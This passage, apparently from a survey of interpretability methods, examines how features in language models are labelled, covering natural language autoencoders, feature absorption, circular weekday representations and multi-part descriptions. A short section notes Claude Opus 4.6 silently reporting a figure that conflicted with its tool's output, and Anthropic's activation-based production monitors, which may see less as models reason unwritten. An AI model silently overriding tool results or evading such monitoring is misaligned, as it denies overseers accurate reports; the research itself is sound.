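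Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from the model under study. The first receives the vector $h$ for one token and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. As Anthropic explains in its plain-language account, one can't check directly whether a description is accurate, so the developers treat it as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Training minimises the average squared error, and the team reports the fraction of variance explained,

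$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always returning the average scores 0.

Training from scratch produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries of text snippets. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries while imagining what a language model would be processing at the end of each snippet. This stage brought the FVE to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

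An NLA describes everything that a vector represents at one token, not the contribution of a single feature, so it gives different information from a feature label. For example, it could show that the vector represents the search for a buyer, but not which latent carries this information or what that latent does elsewhere.

When the researchers had a model compress the descriptions to two or three sentences, the reconstructions became substantially worse. Even for a single token, then, two or three sentences lose much of what the longer description conveys. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French did little harm, which suggests that the information lies in the ordinary meaning of the text and not in a hidden code.

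### Tests and errors of these descriptions

One way to test a description is to edit it. Given a couplet's first line ending in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words such as "carrot", then converted both versions back into vectors and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

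Other tests compared the descriptions with independent evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language, and they later found such examples. In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of SAE features supported this.

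The descriptions also contain many false statements about the text the model has read. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA's description included a source, "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that did not appear in the passage. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or details. A statement was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant as training continued.

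Good reconstruction does not rule out such errors. If a description names the wrong Korean chronicle, the name can still help the second model reconstruct the true theme of Korean history. Deleting true statements from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. Researchers can check statements about the text by reading it, but they have no such check for statements about what the model is inferring or planning, which interest them most.

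The first model may also add its own inferences. An SAE's encoder applies a simple fixed operation to the activity, whereas an NLA is a capable language model that could infer what is likely from a few clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that questions make this problem worse because they suggest an answer. When the researchers trained NLAs to answer questions, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to ten percentage points. One of these models answered a question about bypassing electronic locks with an elaborate, made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

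The method also requires a lot of computation. A feature's label can be reused once it is written, but an NLA writes about 500 tokens for every token it describes. A 10,000-token conversation would need five million tokens of description, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of anything much longer. Anthropic is also developing a simpler tool, the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out concepts as individual words. In October 2026, the company described an improved version that more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, though it presented this as preliminary work.

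Despite these errors, Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, though its interpretability team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that the team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully explaining models through their components and now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so reading its written reasoning may reveal less.

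## Features that combine several concepts or form part of a larger structure

Some features depend on several concepts at once, even within a single text and at a single activation strength. Whether one sentence can adequately describe such a feature depends on how the concepts combine.

### Four ways to combine concepts

A feature is a conjunction if it is active only where two concepts occur together, like a latent for German physicists. It is a disjunction if either concept is enough, for example clothing or the name Ernest. A rule with exceptions covers one concept except where another is also present, such as words that start with S apart from "short". A truth table gives the result for every combination of the two concepts:

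| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Conjunction | Disjunction | Concept 1, except concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | active | active | inactive |
| present | absent | inactive | active | active |
| absent | present | inactive | active | inactive |
| absent | absent | inactive | inactive | inactive |

Finally, a feature can be part of a set that is meaningful only as a whole. Suppose a model represents compass directions with two latents, A and B:

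| Direction | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| North | active | active |
| East | active | inactive |
| West | inactive | active |
| South | inactive | inactive |

"North or east" is an accurate label for latent A, but a reader needs both latents to know the direction.

Short labels can express conjunctions well because English forms them by putting words side by side, as in "German physicists", so each further condition adds only a word or two. A disjunction needs another phrase for every alternative, unless the alternatives share a named property. The label for a rule with exceptions stays short only if the exceptions are few or have something in common. If a feature is part of a set, its label has to mention the other members, and $n$ latents that are each on or off have $2^n$ joint states. Logical operators can make such combinations unambiguous, but they don't shorten a list of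 unrelated items.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), by Mu and Andreas, shows how long such lists can get. They studied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, and searched for the logical formula that best matched each neuron. Formulas of length 5 were useful, but the fit kept improving past length 30. Some formulas were simple, such as the one for a neuron that was active for contradictions in which only the first sentence contained the word "man".

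A list may also be a sign that the explainer has missed what its items share. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that Cammarata now interprets the famous neuron for cat faces and car fronts as a detector of a shape that both have. Zhang, Lin and colleagues conclude that whether a neuron looks polysemantic depends on the concepts one compares it with. Unlike a detector of only cat faces and car fronts, a shape detector should also respond to other objects with the same shape.

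### Conjunctions and their parts

SAE training can itself produce latents that represent conjunctions of concepts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives an example with two shapes and three colours. A small SAE might learn five latents, one for each shape and colour, and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn six latents, one for each combination, and the sparsity constraint favours this set because only one latent is active for the same square.

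Labels like "blue square" are short and exact, but they make it harder to find everything the model represents about blue. With 10 colours and 20 shapes, there would be 200 combined latents instead of 30 simple ones, and a reader interested in blue would have to find 20 of them.

Other researchers have split latents into parts by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites an example in which a latent for Einstein split into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". These parts describe the latent's direction, not when it is active, so a latent for Einstein need not respond to Werner Heisenberg, who was also a German physicist.

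An informal experiment tested whether features respond to the parts of a concept that their labels suggest. For randomly chosen latents in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, the experimenter had ChatGPT name five parts of the labelled concept and write three phrases about each. About 35% of the latents responded to all five parts. Others responded to something narrower than the label. One latent labelled "Denmark's historical and political context" was active mostly on war, especially the German occupation in the Second World War. About a third of the latents responded to none of the phrases. One of these was labelled as responding to statistical terms in research studies, but was inactive on regressions, correlations and p-values.

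These figures are weak evidence about the labels. The sample was small, and ChatGPT sometimes described what should activate a latent without including it, for example by writing about curly braces instead of using them. The method is also poorly suited to labels that combine concepts. A latent for German physicists should be inactive on a phrase about Germany alone, so its inactivity there doesn't show that the label is wrong. A better test would use texts about German physicists, other Germans, other physicists, and people who are neither.

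Zhang and colleagues looked for conjunctions more systematically in 36 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They combined simple properties of tokens, such as starting with S and having a leading space, and searched for a latent that matched both. For every type of combination, a single latent reached an F1 score above 0.7 in at most 0.3% of cases. SAEs may learn conjunctions that are common or useful, like Einstein, but they evidently don't provide a latent for just any pair of properties.

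Two latents can express a conjunction together, however. Zhang and colleagues took 120 pairs of latents that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance. For each pair, they asked a language model for a rule of at most 20 words describing the tokens that activated both latents. The rule had an F1 score above 0.7 for 31% of the pairs. For example, one latent was active on the names of ancient peoples and places, and another on words for outdated things. Both were active on words about ancient times, such as "fossil" and "antiquity". Tokens that activated one latent but not the other were much harder to describe, and only 1% to 4% of the rules for them had an F1 score above 0.7.

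### Feature absorption

The best-known examples of features that follow rules with exceptions come from feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues discovered while testing whether SAE latents track the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", even though the model could spell that word. Latent 1085 was active on "short" instead.

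The researchers tested whether latent 1085 had taken over the first-letter information by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts this letter from the model's activity. The probe's direction for S had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the decoder direction of latent 1085, about a fifth of its similarity with the decoder direction of latent 6510. But latent 1085 activated about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters, but not when the researchers first removed the part of the latent that pointed in the probe's direction.

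Because of absorption, latent 6510 is not active on "short", although its label, "words that start with S", implies that it is. The label "the word 'short'" correctly describes when latent 1085 is active, but omits that this latent also provides the model with the word's first letter.

The sparsity constraint causes this. The word "short" always starts with S, so an SAE with a separate latent for each concept has to activate both latents on that word. If the SAE instead adds the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent, it can keep the general "starts with S" latent inactive there and reconstruct the input equally well.

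Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four features, one active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent for each. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, and the SAE stopped activating the common feature's latent whenever the rarer feature was present. For these two features, this reduces the average number of active latents per input from 0.30 to 0.25.

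They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this kind of set-up. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the proof compares only one family of solutions, under simplified conditions, and so does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs features. It also notes that the experiment on "short" concerns one latent in one SAE. However, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. They defined the absorption rate as the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number whose first letter the probe identifies, and found higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs. These rates probably underestimate absorption, because a token counts only if the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent has by far the largest effect.

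*HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which a general latent replaces the specific ones. An SAE might have a latent for fruit but none for apples, bananas or pears. The paper calculates when this is cheaper. Suppose $k$ specific concepts are active at once, and the general direction leaves out a part of size $\alpha$ from each. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, separate latents cost $k\lambda$, while one general latent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $k\alpha^2$. The costs are equal at

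$$\lambda_c=\frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For three fruits and $\alpha=0.5$, the threshold is 0.375. Above it, the SAE does better with one latent. "Fruit" is a good label for that latent, but the SAE loses the differences between the fruits.

### How long the list of exceptions gets

A label could name each exception if there were only a few. Zhang and colleagues studied how many exceptions there are, again using first letters. In an SAE with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for S missed 682 of the tokens that start with S. Other latents had absorbed 486 of these, and one latent accounted for 306. That latent was active on "st" anywhere in a token, including in "isStatic" and "RestController". A short label such as "S near the start of a token, except many that start with 'st'" can therefore cover most of the absorbed tokens.

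In an SAE with about 65,000 latents and 40 active per token, the exceptions were spread across far more latents. About 79 latents absorbed tokens from each letter, and the top 26 accounted for half of the absorbed tokens. Most represented a word or word stem, often together with its translations, such as "home", "hogar" and "hjem". A label that listed every exception would be a page long. "Starts with H, unless a more specific latent is active" would be short and fairly accurate, but a reader would also need the other latents' labels to use it.

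Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, not a specific concept inside a general one. They found that almost none of the 7,067 absorbing latents were active only on tokens that activated the main latent. This partly follows from their definitions, since a latent that replaces another is active where the other is not. About half of the absorbing latents' tokens did not start with the letter in question, which is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

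The number of exceptions also depends on how many latents per token the researcher allows the SAE to activate. With 40 active latents per token, a more specific latent replaced the main one on 35% of a letter's tokens. With 160, this fell to 4%. With 640, it fell to zero, but the main latent was active on at least half of the tokens for each of about nine letters. The label for the same concept in the same model may thus need dozens of exceptions, a few exceptions or a list of about nine letters.

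### Latents for first letters

Absorption concerns the tokens a latent misses, but Zhang and colleagues also asked how many extra tokens a latent includes. For each of the 26 letters in each of the 36 SAEs, they considered the latents active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall. This gave 936 SAE-letter pairs.

The latent matched the letter in only 5% of the pairs, even though a match required just 70% of the latent's tokens to start with the letter. In 55% of the pairs, the latent covered nearly all of the letter's tokens (median 97%) but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. For a typical latent of this kind, the label "starts with B" would have a precision of about 0.97 but a recall of about 0.36. In the remaining pairs, the latent also covered another letter, or no suitable latent existed. Choosing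 the latent with the best F1 score instead also produced a match in 5% of the pairs.

Many of the extra tokens have the letter near the start, not at it. For example, the latent for B was active on "getBean" and "listBox". Depending on the letter, latents were active on 25% to 90% of tokens with the letter second but not first, compared with 3% to 27% of tokens with it in neither position. The researchers therefore suggest "the letter near the start" as a rough description.

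However, no description they tried was accurate. They compared four simple ones: "starts with the letter", "among the first two letters", "among the first three letters" and "contains the letter". They also had Claude Haiku 5.5 write a rule of at most 20 words after seeing 30 tokens that activated the latent and 30 that did not. On the whole vocabulary, the four simple descriptions and the model-written rules all had typical F1 scores between 0.55 and 0.65.

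Some of these descriptions had looked better in a smaller test, which used equal numbers of active and inactive tokens. There, "contains the letter" scored 0.78 and the model-written rules scored 0.73, compared with 0.56 for "starts with the letter". A rule for B scored 0.93 on such a sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. Balanced samples favour broad descriptions. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a rule matches 90% of these and 2% of the rest. In a sample of 1,000 active and 1,000 inactive tokens, the rule wrongly matches 20 tokens and has an F1 score of 0.94. In the whole vocabulary, it wrongly matches 1,980, and its F1 score falls to 0.46.

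These latents may still have good short descriptions, since the researchers tested only five for each. But the results give a reason why rules about spelling may not be enough. Most of the tokens the latents missed were not English. The latent for B, for instance, missed Indonesian verbs that start with "ber-". The model represented the first letter of these tokens only weakly, and other latents had not absorbed the tokens. A latent's boundary may therefore depend on how strongly the model represents a token's first letter, which a reader cannot tell by looking at the token.

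### Days of the week

Days of the week are the standard example of features that form a larger structure. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), by Engels and colleagues, used SAEs to find circular representations of the days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Consecutive days are next to each other on the circle, including Sunday and Monday. The researchers also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions like "What day is two days after Monday?"

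Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a circle, with Monday at an angle of 0°. The position of day $n$, counting Monday as 0, is

$$\big(\cos(2\pi n/7),\ \sin(2\pi n/7)\big).$$

The horizontal coordinate is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. "How close the day is to Monday" is a good short label for it. But even with a good label, this coordinate alone isn't enough to predict its value two days later, which is −0.90 if the starting day is Tuesday and 0.62 if it is Sunday, although both days start at 0.62.

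An SAE need not learn these two coordinates. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how many directions it takes to cover a feature that fills $d$ dimensions. If at most $k$ directions can be active at once and $k$ is less than $d$, the number $N$ satisfies

$$N \ge C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k},$$

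where $t$ is the feature's distance from the origin, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed, and $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For a circle, $d$ is 2. If only one latent is active at a time and the error may be at most 10% of the radius, simple geometry gives a minimum of 32 latents, each covering a short arc. Halving the error roughly doubles the number of latents for a circle and quadruples it for a sphere.

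Two directions are enough to represent a circle if both can be active at once. But Dalili and Mahdavi proved that a common sparsity penalty, the sum of all activations, favours the larger set of directions. If an SAE uses two perpendicular directions to represent a point halfway between them, their activations must add up to 1.41 times the point's distance from the origin. A single latent pointing straight at the point needs only an activation equal to that distance. The SAE would therefore tend to split the circle into many latents, each covering a narrow range of directions.

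The bound assumes that the feature varies continuously over some range. If the model uses only seven points on the circle, seven latents can represent them exactly, and "Monday" is a good label for one of them. If the circle represents continuous time, some latents may also represent positions like "late on Monday".

Engels and colleagues favoured the continuous reading because phrases like "early morning" moved a day's representation towards the previous day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They found the same shifts, but none was larger than 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When they moved a day's representation halfway towards its neighbour, the model's predicted time for an event changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally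 large change in a direction outside the circle moved the prediction by one to two hours.

When a prompt mentioned two possible days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation moved towards the centre of the circle but stayed in line with one of the days, so these prompts did not fill the gaps between days either. In ordinary web text, the days also formed seven separate clusters once the researchers subtracted the effect of the preceding words. When they steered around the circle in an early layer, the model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days.

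Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven discrete states. If so, one label per day can identify which day the model represents, though the labels leave out the days' circular order. The result may not extend to continuous concepts like colour, which the researchers have not tested. They also cite later work showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its calculations, so a circular arrangement alone does not show that the parts work together.

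### Four features for one word

Grindrod asks more generally what a single feature means. A natural view is that features are basic units from which a model composes a word's meaning. For example, "king" might consist of "masculine", "royal" and "leader", each to some degree. The alternative is holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words.

Grindrod's main example is "growing" in the fourth sentence of *Moby Dick*, where the narrator describes "growing grim about the mouth". In the small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, four latents contributed noticeably at this word. People had labelled them as "grow" or "grown", words ending in "-ing", words predicting "me", "myself" or "I", and verbs related to the body. These labels describe the word's role in the sentence quite well only when combined, although the latent for "grow" carries most of the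 core meaning.

The example also shows that a feature's label can obscure its role in a combination. The automatic label for the fourth latent described physical actions and states that involve force or effort, which doesn't fit "growing grim". Its strongest examples, such as "his knees flexed" and "her nostrils flared", suggest that it responds to verbs that go with a part of the body, which fits the narrator's mouth.

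Grindrod doubts that such latents are the basic parts of meaning. An SAE can rebuild a model's activity by adding up latents, but this does not make the latents units of meaning. One could print every English word, cut each printout into ten strips and rebuild many words from shared strips, without learning anything about what the words mean. Latents are also often highly specific, and the largest SAEs have far more latents than a language has words. Absorption strengthens the objection, because it can produce a latent for women's names other than "Lily". Grindrod concludes that features are better understood as units at the same level as words, with meanings that depend on how close they are to other features and words.

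Individual labels are still useful under this argument, because a reader can predict the latents for "grow" and "-ing" separately, each from its own label. However, one label does not give the meaning of the whole word in its context. Grindrod chose "growing" because unusually few latents were active on it, so most words would need more than four labels.

The holistic view requires features to be separate units, because a continuous space of directions would contain infinitely many features. Grindrod thinks a point halfway between the features for salt and air conditioning is unlikely to mean anything. The results on weekdays support this in one case, where the space between two related concepts also seems to be empty.

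### Labels for groups

If a feature is meaningful only as part of a set, researchers could label the set instead. The label "day of the week, in calendar order" describes the whole circle, and a separate note could list which day each latent represents. In the compass example, the label "compass direction" would need only a small table showing what each combination of A and B means.

Dalili and Mahdavi built an SAE whose basic unit is a group of directions. The sparsity constraint limits how many groups are active but does not penalise using several directions within a group, so it no longer favours splitting a circle across units. On GPT-2, the average absorption rate for first letters was 4.6%, compared with 11.4% for the best ordinary SAE trained on the same data. The units were about as easy to label automatically, scoring 0.833 compared with 0.840 for the best ordinary SAE.

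For ordinary SAEs, researchers first have to decide which latents belong together, and simultaneous activation isn't enough to establish this. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) describe a latent for expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning", that was also weakly active whenever another latent responded to words like "Republican" and "Democrat". By the usual test, the political latent would count as a more specific version of the time latent. Zhang and colleagues also found pairs of latents that were active together 18 times as often as expected by chance, yet the tokens they shared had no describable pattern.

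Cao and colleagues therefore also require the decoder directions of both the general and the specific latent to point towards the specific concept, which they locate with a probe. The time latent met this requirement for more specific expressions of time but not for political words. In the SAE they built on this principle, a specific latent can be active only when its general latent is active too, so it cannot activate in place of the general one.

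Human categories do not reliably predict how latents are grouped either. Zhang and colleagues found that weekdays and months often had separate latents, but these were usually not contained in the latent for time. In 60% of cases, a list of related words and its broader category did not have nested latents, compared with 13% for random subsets of the category. Grouping by the latents themselves worked better when the general latent was active on less than 1% of tokens. In 70% of such pairs, the specific latent was a kind of the general one, such as Reuters and CNN under news media.

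Group labels work best when the same latents belong together in every text, as the days of the week do. The four latents for "growing" do not form such a group, because the latent for "grow" also helps represent "grown", where the latent for "-ing" should be inactive. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million possible pairs and many more groups of four, so researchers cannot label every combination in advance. For a word like "growing", they can label each latent separately and describe the combination only where it occurs.

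## Descriptions in several parts

Some methods give a feature several labels, or use separate fields to describe what activates it and what it does. The extra length makes a good fit easier to reach. The best possible score for a label of up to $n$ words, $F^*_n$, can never fall as $n$ grows, because every shorter label is still allowed. A list of every text that activates the feature would fit perfectly but explain nothing. So a higher score doesn't by itself make a longer description better. That also depends on what a single label could have scored under the same conditions and how much more a person has to read.

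### Five labels for every feature

PRISM, a method from Kopf and colleagues, always produces five labels per feature. It starts from English web texts of 512 tokens, averages the feature's activation over each text, and samples 1,000 texts from the top percentile of these averages. An embedding model then turns each sampled text into a vector that reflects its content, and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into five groups. For each group, Gemini 1.5 Pro receives the 20 texts with the highest averages, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a label for what the texts have in common.

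PRISM also estimates how polysemantic the feature is. It converts the five labels $s_1,\dots,s_5$ into vectors $e(s_i)$ and averages the cosine similarity over the ten possible pairs:

$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}\cos\big(e(s_i),e(s_j)\big).$$

A low score means the labels describe different things. One neuron in GPT-2 XL scored 0.38, and people who labelled the same groups of texts rated the coherence of their own labels at 0.40. For an SAE latent whose labels all mentioned time, the score and the human rating were both high.

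Labels can also differ because they are wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, the five labels of a neuron were often hardly more alike than labels from different neurons. These labels may be bad guesses rather than a sign that the neurons respond to many unrelated concepts, since texts written from them activated the neurons little more than random texts did. The clustering may also create false variety, because it groups whole texts by content. A neuron that is active only on the word "stop" could get one label about traffic, one about sport and one about medicine.

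Kopf and colleagues compared PRISM with methods that write one description per feature, on about 60 features from each of four models. They scored the methods by the AUC described earlier, where 0.5 is chance.

| | GPT-2 XL neurons | Llama 3.1 8B neurons | GPT-2 Small latents | Gemma 2 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, best of five labels | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| PRISM, average of five labels | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
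| Best method with one description | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

For GPT-2 XL, the single descriptions are those GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI in 2023. The best of the five PRISM labels scores 0.21 higher than these descriptions, but the average PRISM label scores only 0.01 higher. A reader who can't tell which of the five labels is best can expect only the average score.

The best score out of five overstates the quality of the labels because it rises with the number of tries, even if none of the labels is any good. The labels that Kopf and colleagues borrowed from other neurons averaged only 0.52, but the best of five scored 0.65, as high as OpenAI's labels, which GPT-4 had written for the right neurons.

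Some of this is luck in the test itself. With only ten written texts and 1,000 random ones per label, the AUC of an uninformative label is 0.5 on average, but if the texts are independent it has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{10+1000+1}{12\cdot 10\cdot 1000}}\approx 0.09.$$

The largest of five independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of five useless labels would score about 0.61.

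A fairer comparison would also give the competing method five tries, or would choose PRISM's best label on one set of texts and score it on another. One competitor in the benchmark, the research organisation Transluce, comes close to this for Llama's neurons. It generated several descriptions per neuron and kept the one that did best in simulation, a different test from the benchmark's. Those descriptions scored 0.59 on the benchmark, between PRISM's average of 0.52 and its best of 0.71.

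If a neuron responds to five concepts, five labels should together cover more of its activations than one label can. The best and average scores don't measure this coverage, because PRISM would get the same scores for one accurate label repeated five times as for five equally accurate labels of different concepts. To show the benefit of a list, a test would have to measure recall, the share of activations that at least one label predicts.

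Recall would probably be low on ordinary text, because PRISM takes its examples only from the top percentile. A concept that activates the neuron moderately never gets into the list, and the quartile check described earlier suggests that sampling lower activations too would not easily fix this. Averaging activations over 512 tokens narrows the sample further. A text with an activation of 20 on a single token has an average of 0.04, so it ranks below a text with an activation of 0.1 on every token. This averaging may work poorly for SAE latents, many of which are active on only a few tokens in a text.

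On Gemma 2's latents, Neuronpedia's single labels scored 0.62 and the best of PRISM's five scored 0.54. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.53–0.72 and 0.45–0.62), so the single labels' lead is uncertain. The reason for the lead may be that most of these latents have one concept each, while PRISM's algorithm always makes five groups. Kopf and colleagues found that more groups improve the best label but make the average label worse, because the algorithm starts to split coherent patterns.

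### Splitting a description into single claims

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) takes the number of parts from the description instead of fixing it in advance. GPT-4o writes long, deliberately broad explanations of the texts that most activate a neuron, then splits them into statements with one condition each, such as "activates when it encounters the symbol '#'". A clustering algorithm groups statements with similar meanings and keeps the most central one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each of these for up to five rounds, writing eight new versions per round. A simulator predicts the neuron's activations from each version and scores the version by how well those predictions correlate with the real activations.

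The researchers applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Neurons had about five explanations each in Llama 3.1 8B, and between two and three in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Revision raised the average correlation from 0.40 to 0.46 in Llama, from 0.53 to 0.61 in Gemma and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Qwen.

The unrevised explanations were split in the same way, so these gains are evidence that revision helps, not that splitting does. A test of splitting would need a single explanation revised over the same five rounds. Liu and colleagues compare their method with an existing single-description method only through examples.

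It is also unclear how to read the correlations. A label for one of several concepts can be perfect and still correlate poorly with the neuron as a whole. For a neuron that is rarely active and either on or off, the correlation is approximately

$$r\approx\sqrt{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}.$$

If five concepts account for equal shares of a feature's activations, a perfect label for one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so its correlation is about 0.45. Five flawless explanations would therefore look mediocre if scored separately. Combining their predictions and scoring the result avoids this problem.

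The worked examples show that a description in several parts can omit one pattern and repeat another. For one Llama neuron, GPT-4o's explanations produced 16 statements, two of which were about calculation, with words like "Calculate" and "Compute". None of the six explanations in the final list mentions calculation, and three largely repeat each other, since they all concern the symbol "#" or the start of a comment in computer code. The six total about 145 words.

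Another Llama neuron responds to names such as Corvallis, Stillwater and Pullman. The older method described them as American cities that often appear with a university or a state. *NeuronScope* gives three explanations: the word "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world. The third includes the other two, and a reader can't tell from the list whether the neuron activates on "Paris". The three-word description "American university towns" would fit all eight places named in the older description.

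### Testing several hypotheses

The parts of a description could instead be hypotheses, each kept only if an experiment supports it. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 the ten texts that most activate an SAE feature and asks for four hypotheses, at least one of them about what should leave the feature inactive. GPT-5 writes a text to test each hypothesis, and the researchers' software runs the text through the model and measures the feature's activation. Depending on the result, GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, rewrites it, or keeps it and tries a different text. A review can then lead to more tests, for at most three rounds, before GPT-5 writes the final description from the accepted hypotheses.

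Han and colleagues compared these descriptions with Neuronpedia's on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They measured generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from a description that activate the feature to at least half of its maximum in the ten original texts. Averaged over the 12 layers, it rose from 0.30 with Neuronpedia's descriptions to 0.59 with these. Predictive accuracy, the correlation between simulated and real activations on new texts, rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

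Generative accuracy favours narrow descriptions. Suppose a feature is equally active on legal contracts and on chess openings. Sentences written from the description "legal contracts" would all activate it, so the description would score 1 despite omitting chess openings, and adding them could not improve the score. Predictive accuracy penalises the omission, at least when the new texts include chess openings, but the improvement in predictive accuracy was much smaller.

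Much of the improvement may also come from testing the descriptions rather than from giving them several parts. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature of Qwen3-4B as English negative contractions with "n't". The feature was inactive on "won't" and "don't", so GPT-5 narrowed the label to "can't". The corrected label still describes a single concept. Han and colleagues could have separated the two effects by running the procedure with a single hypothesis, but they did not. They varied the number of initial hypotheses, and predictive accuracy was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with 15. With so few features tested, these differences could be noise.

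In several examples, the second part of the description states what does not activate the feature. For example, one feature of Gemma 2 2B is active on code that locks a resource so that only one process can use it at a time. Its description adds that ordinary uses of "lock", as in a sentence about a door, do not activate it. The second part briefly corrects a mistake that a reader of the first part would probably make, rather than adding a second concept.

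Other features seem to need a list. One in Qwen3-4B is active on "amnesty", "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not on "Amsterdam" or "hamster". The words have similar letters in the middle, but the obvious spelling rule, "contains 'mst'", would wrongly include "Amsterdam" and "hamster" and miss "amnesty".

Boundaries like these are easier to find with close negatives, which are sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) select negative sentences by similarity, because random ones rarely refute a label that is too broad. For the neuron that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "can't", a sentence about a bus stop would refute the label "the word stop", while a sentence about chemistry would not. They also build descriptions from structured components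 and use a tree-based procedure to refine them repeatedly. They report that both additions improve explanations, and that the closer negatives expose biases in existing methods.

### Separate fields for triggers and effects

All the parts so far concern what activates a feature. A description can also state how the feature affects the model's output, which may be quite different. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active on sentences about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it made the model produce more words about war. Either observation alone is misleading, but together they suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social contexts, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

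They obtained the second half in two ways. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest results. The second amplifies the feature while the model reads 32 short prompts, and lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini then turned each list into a description. The first way needs only one matrix multiplication and no texts, so it also works for features that researchers had considered "dead" because no known text activated them.

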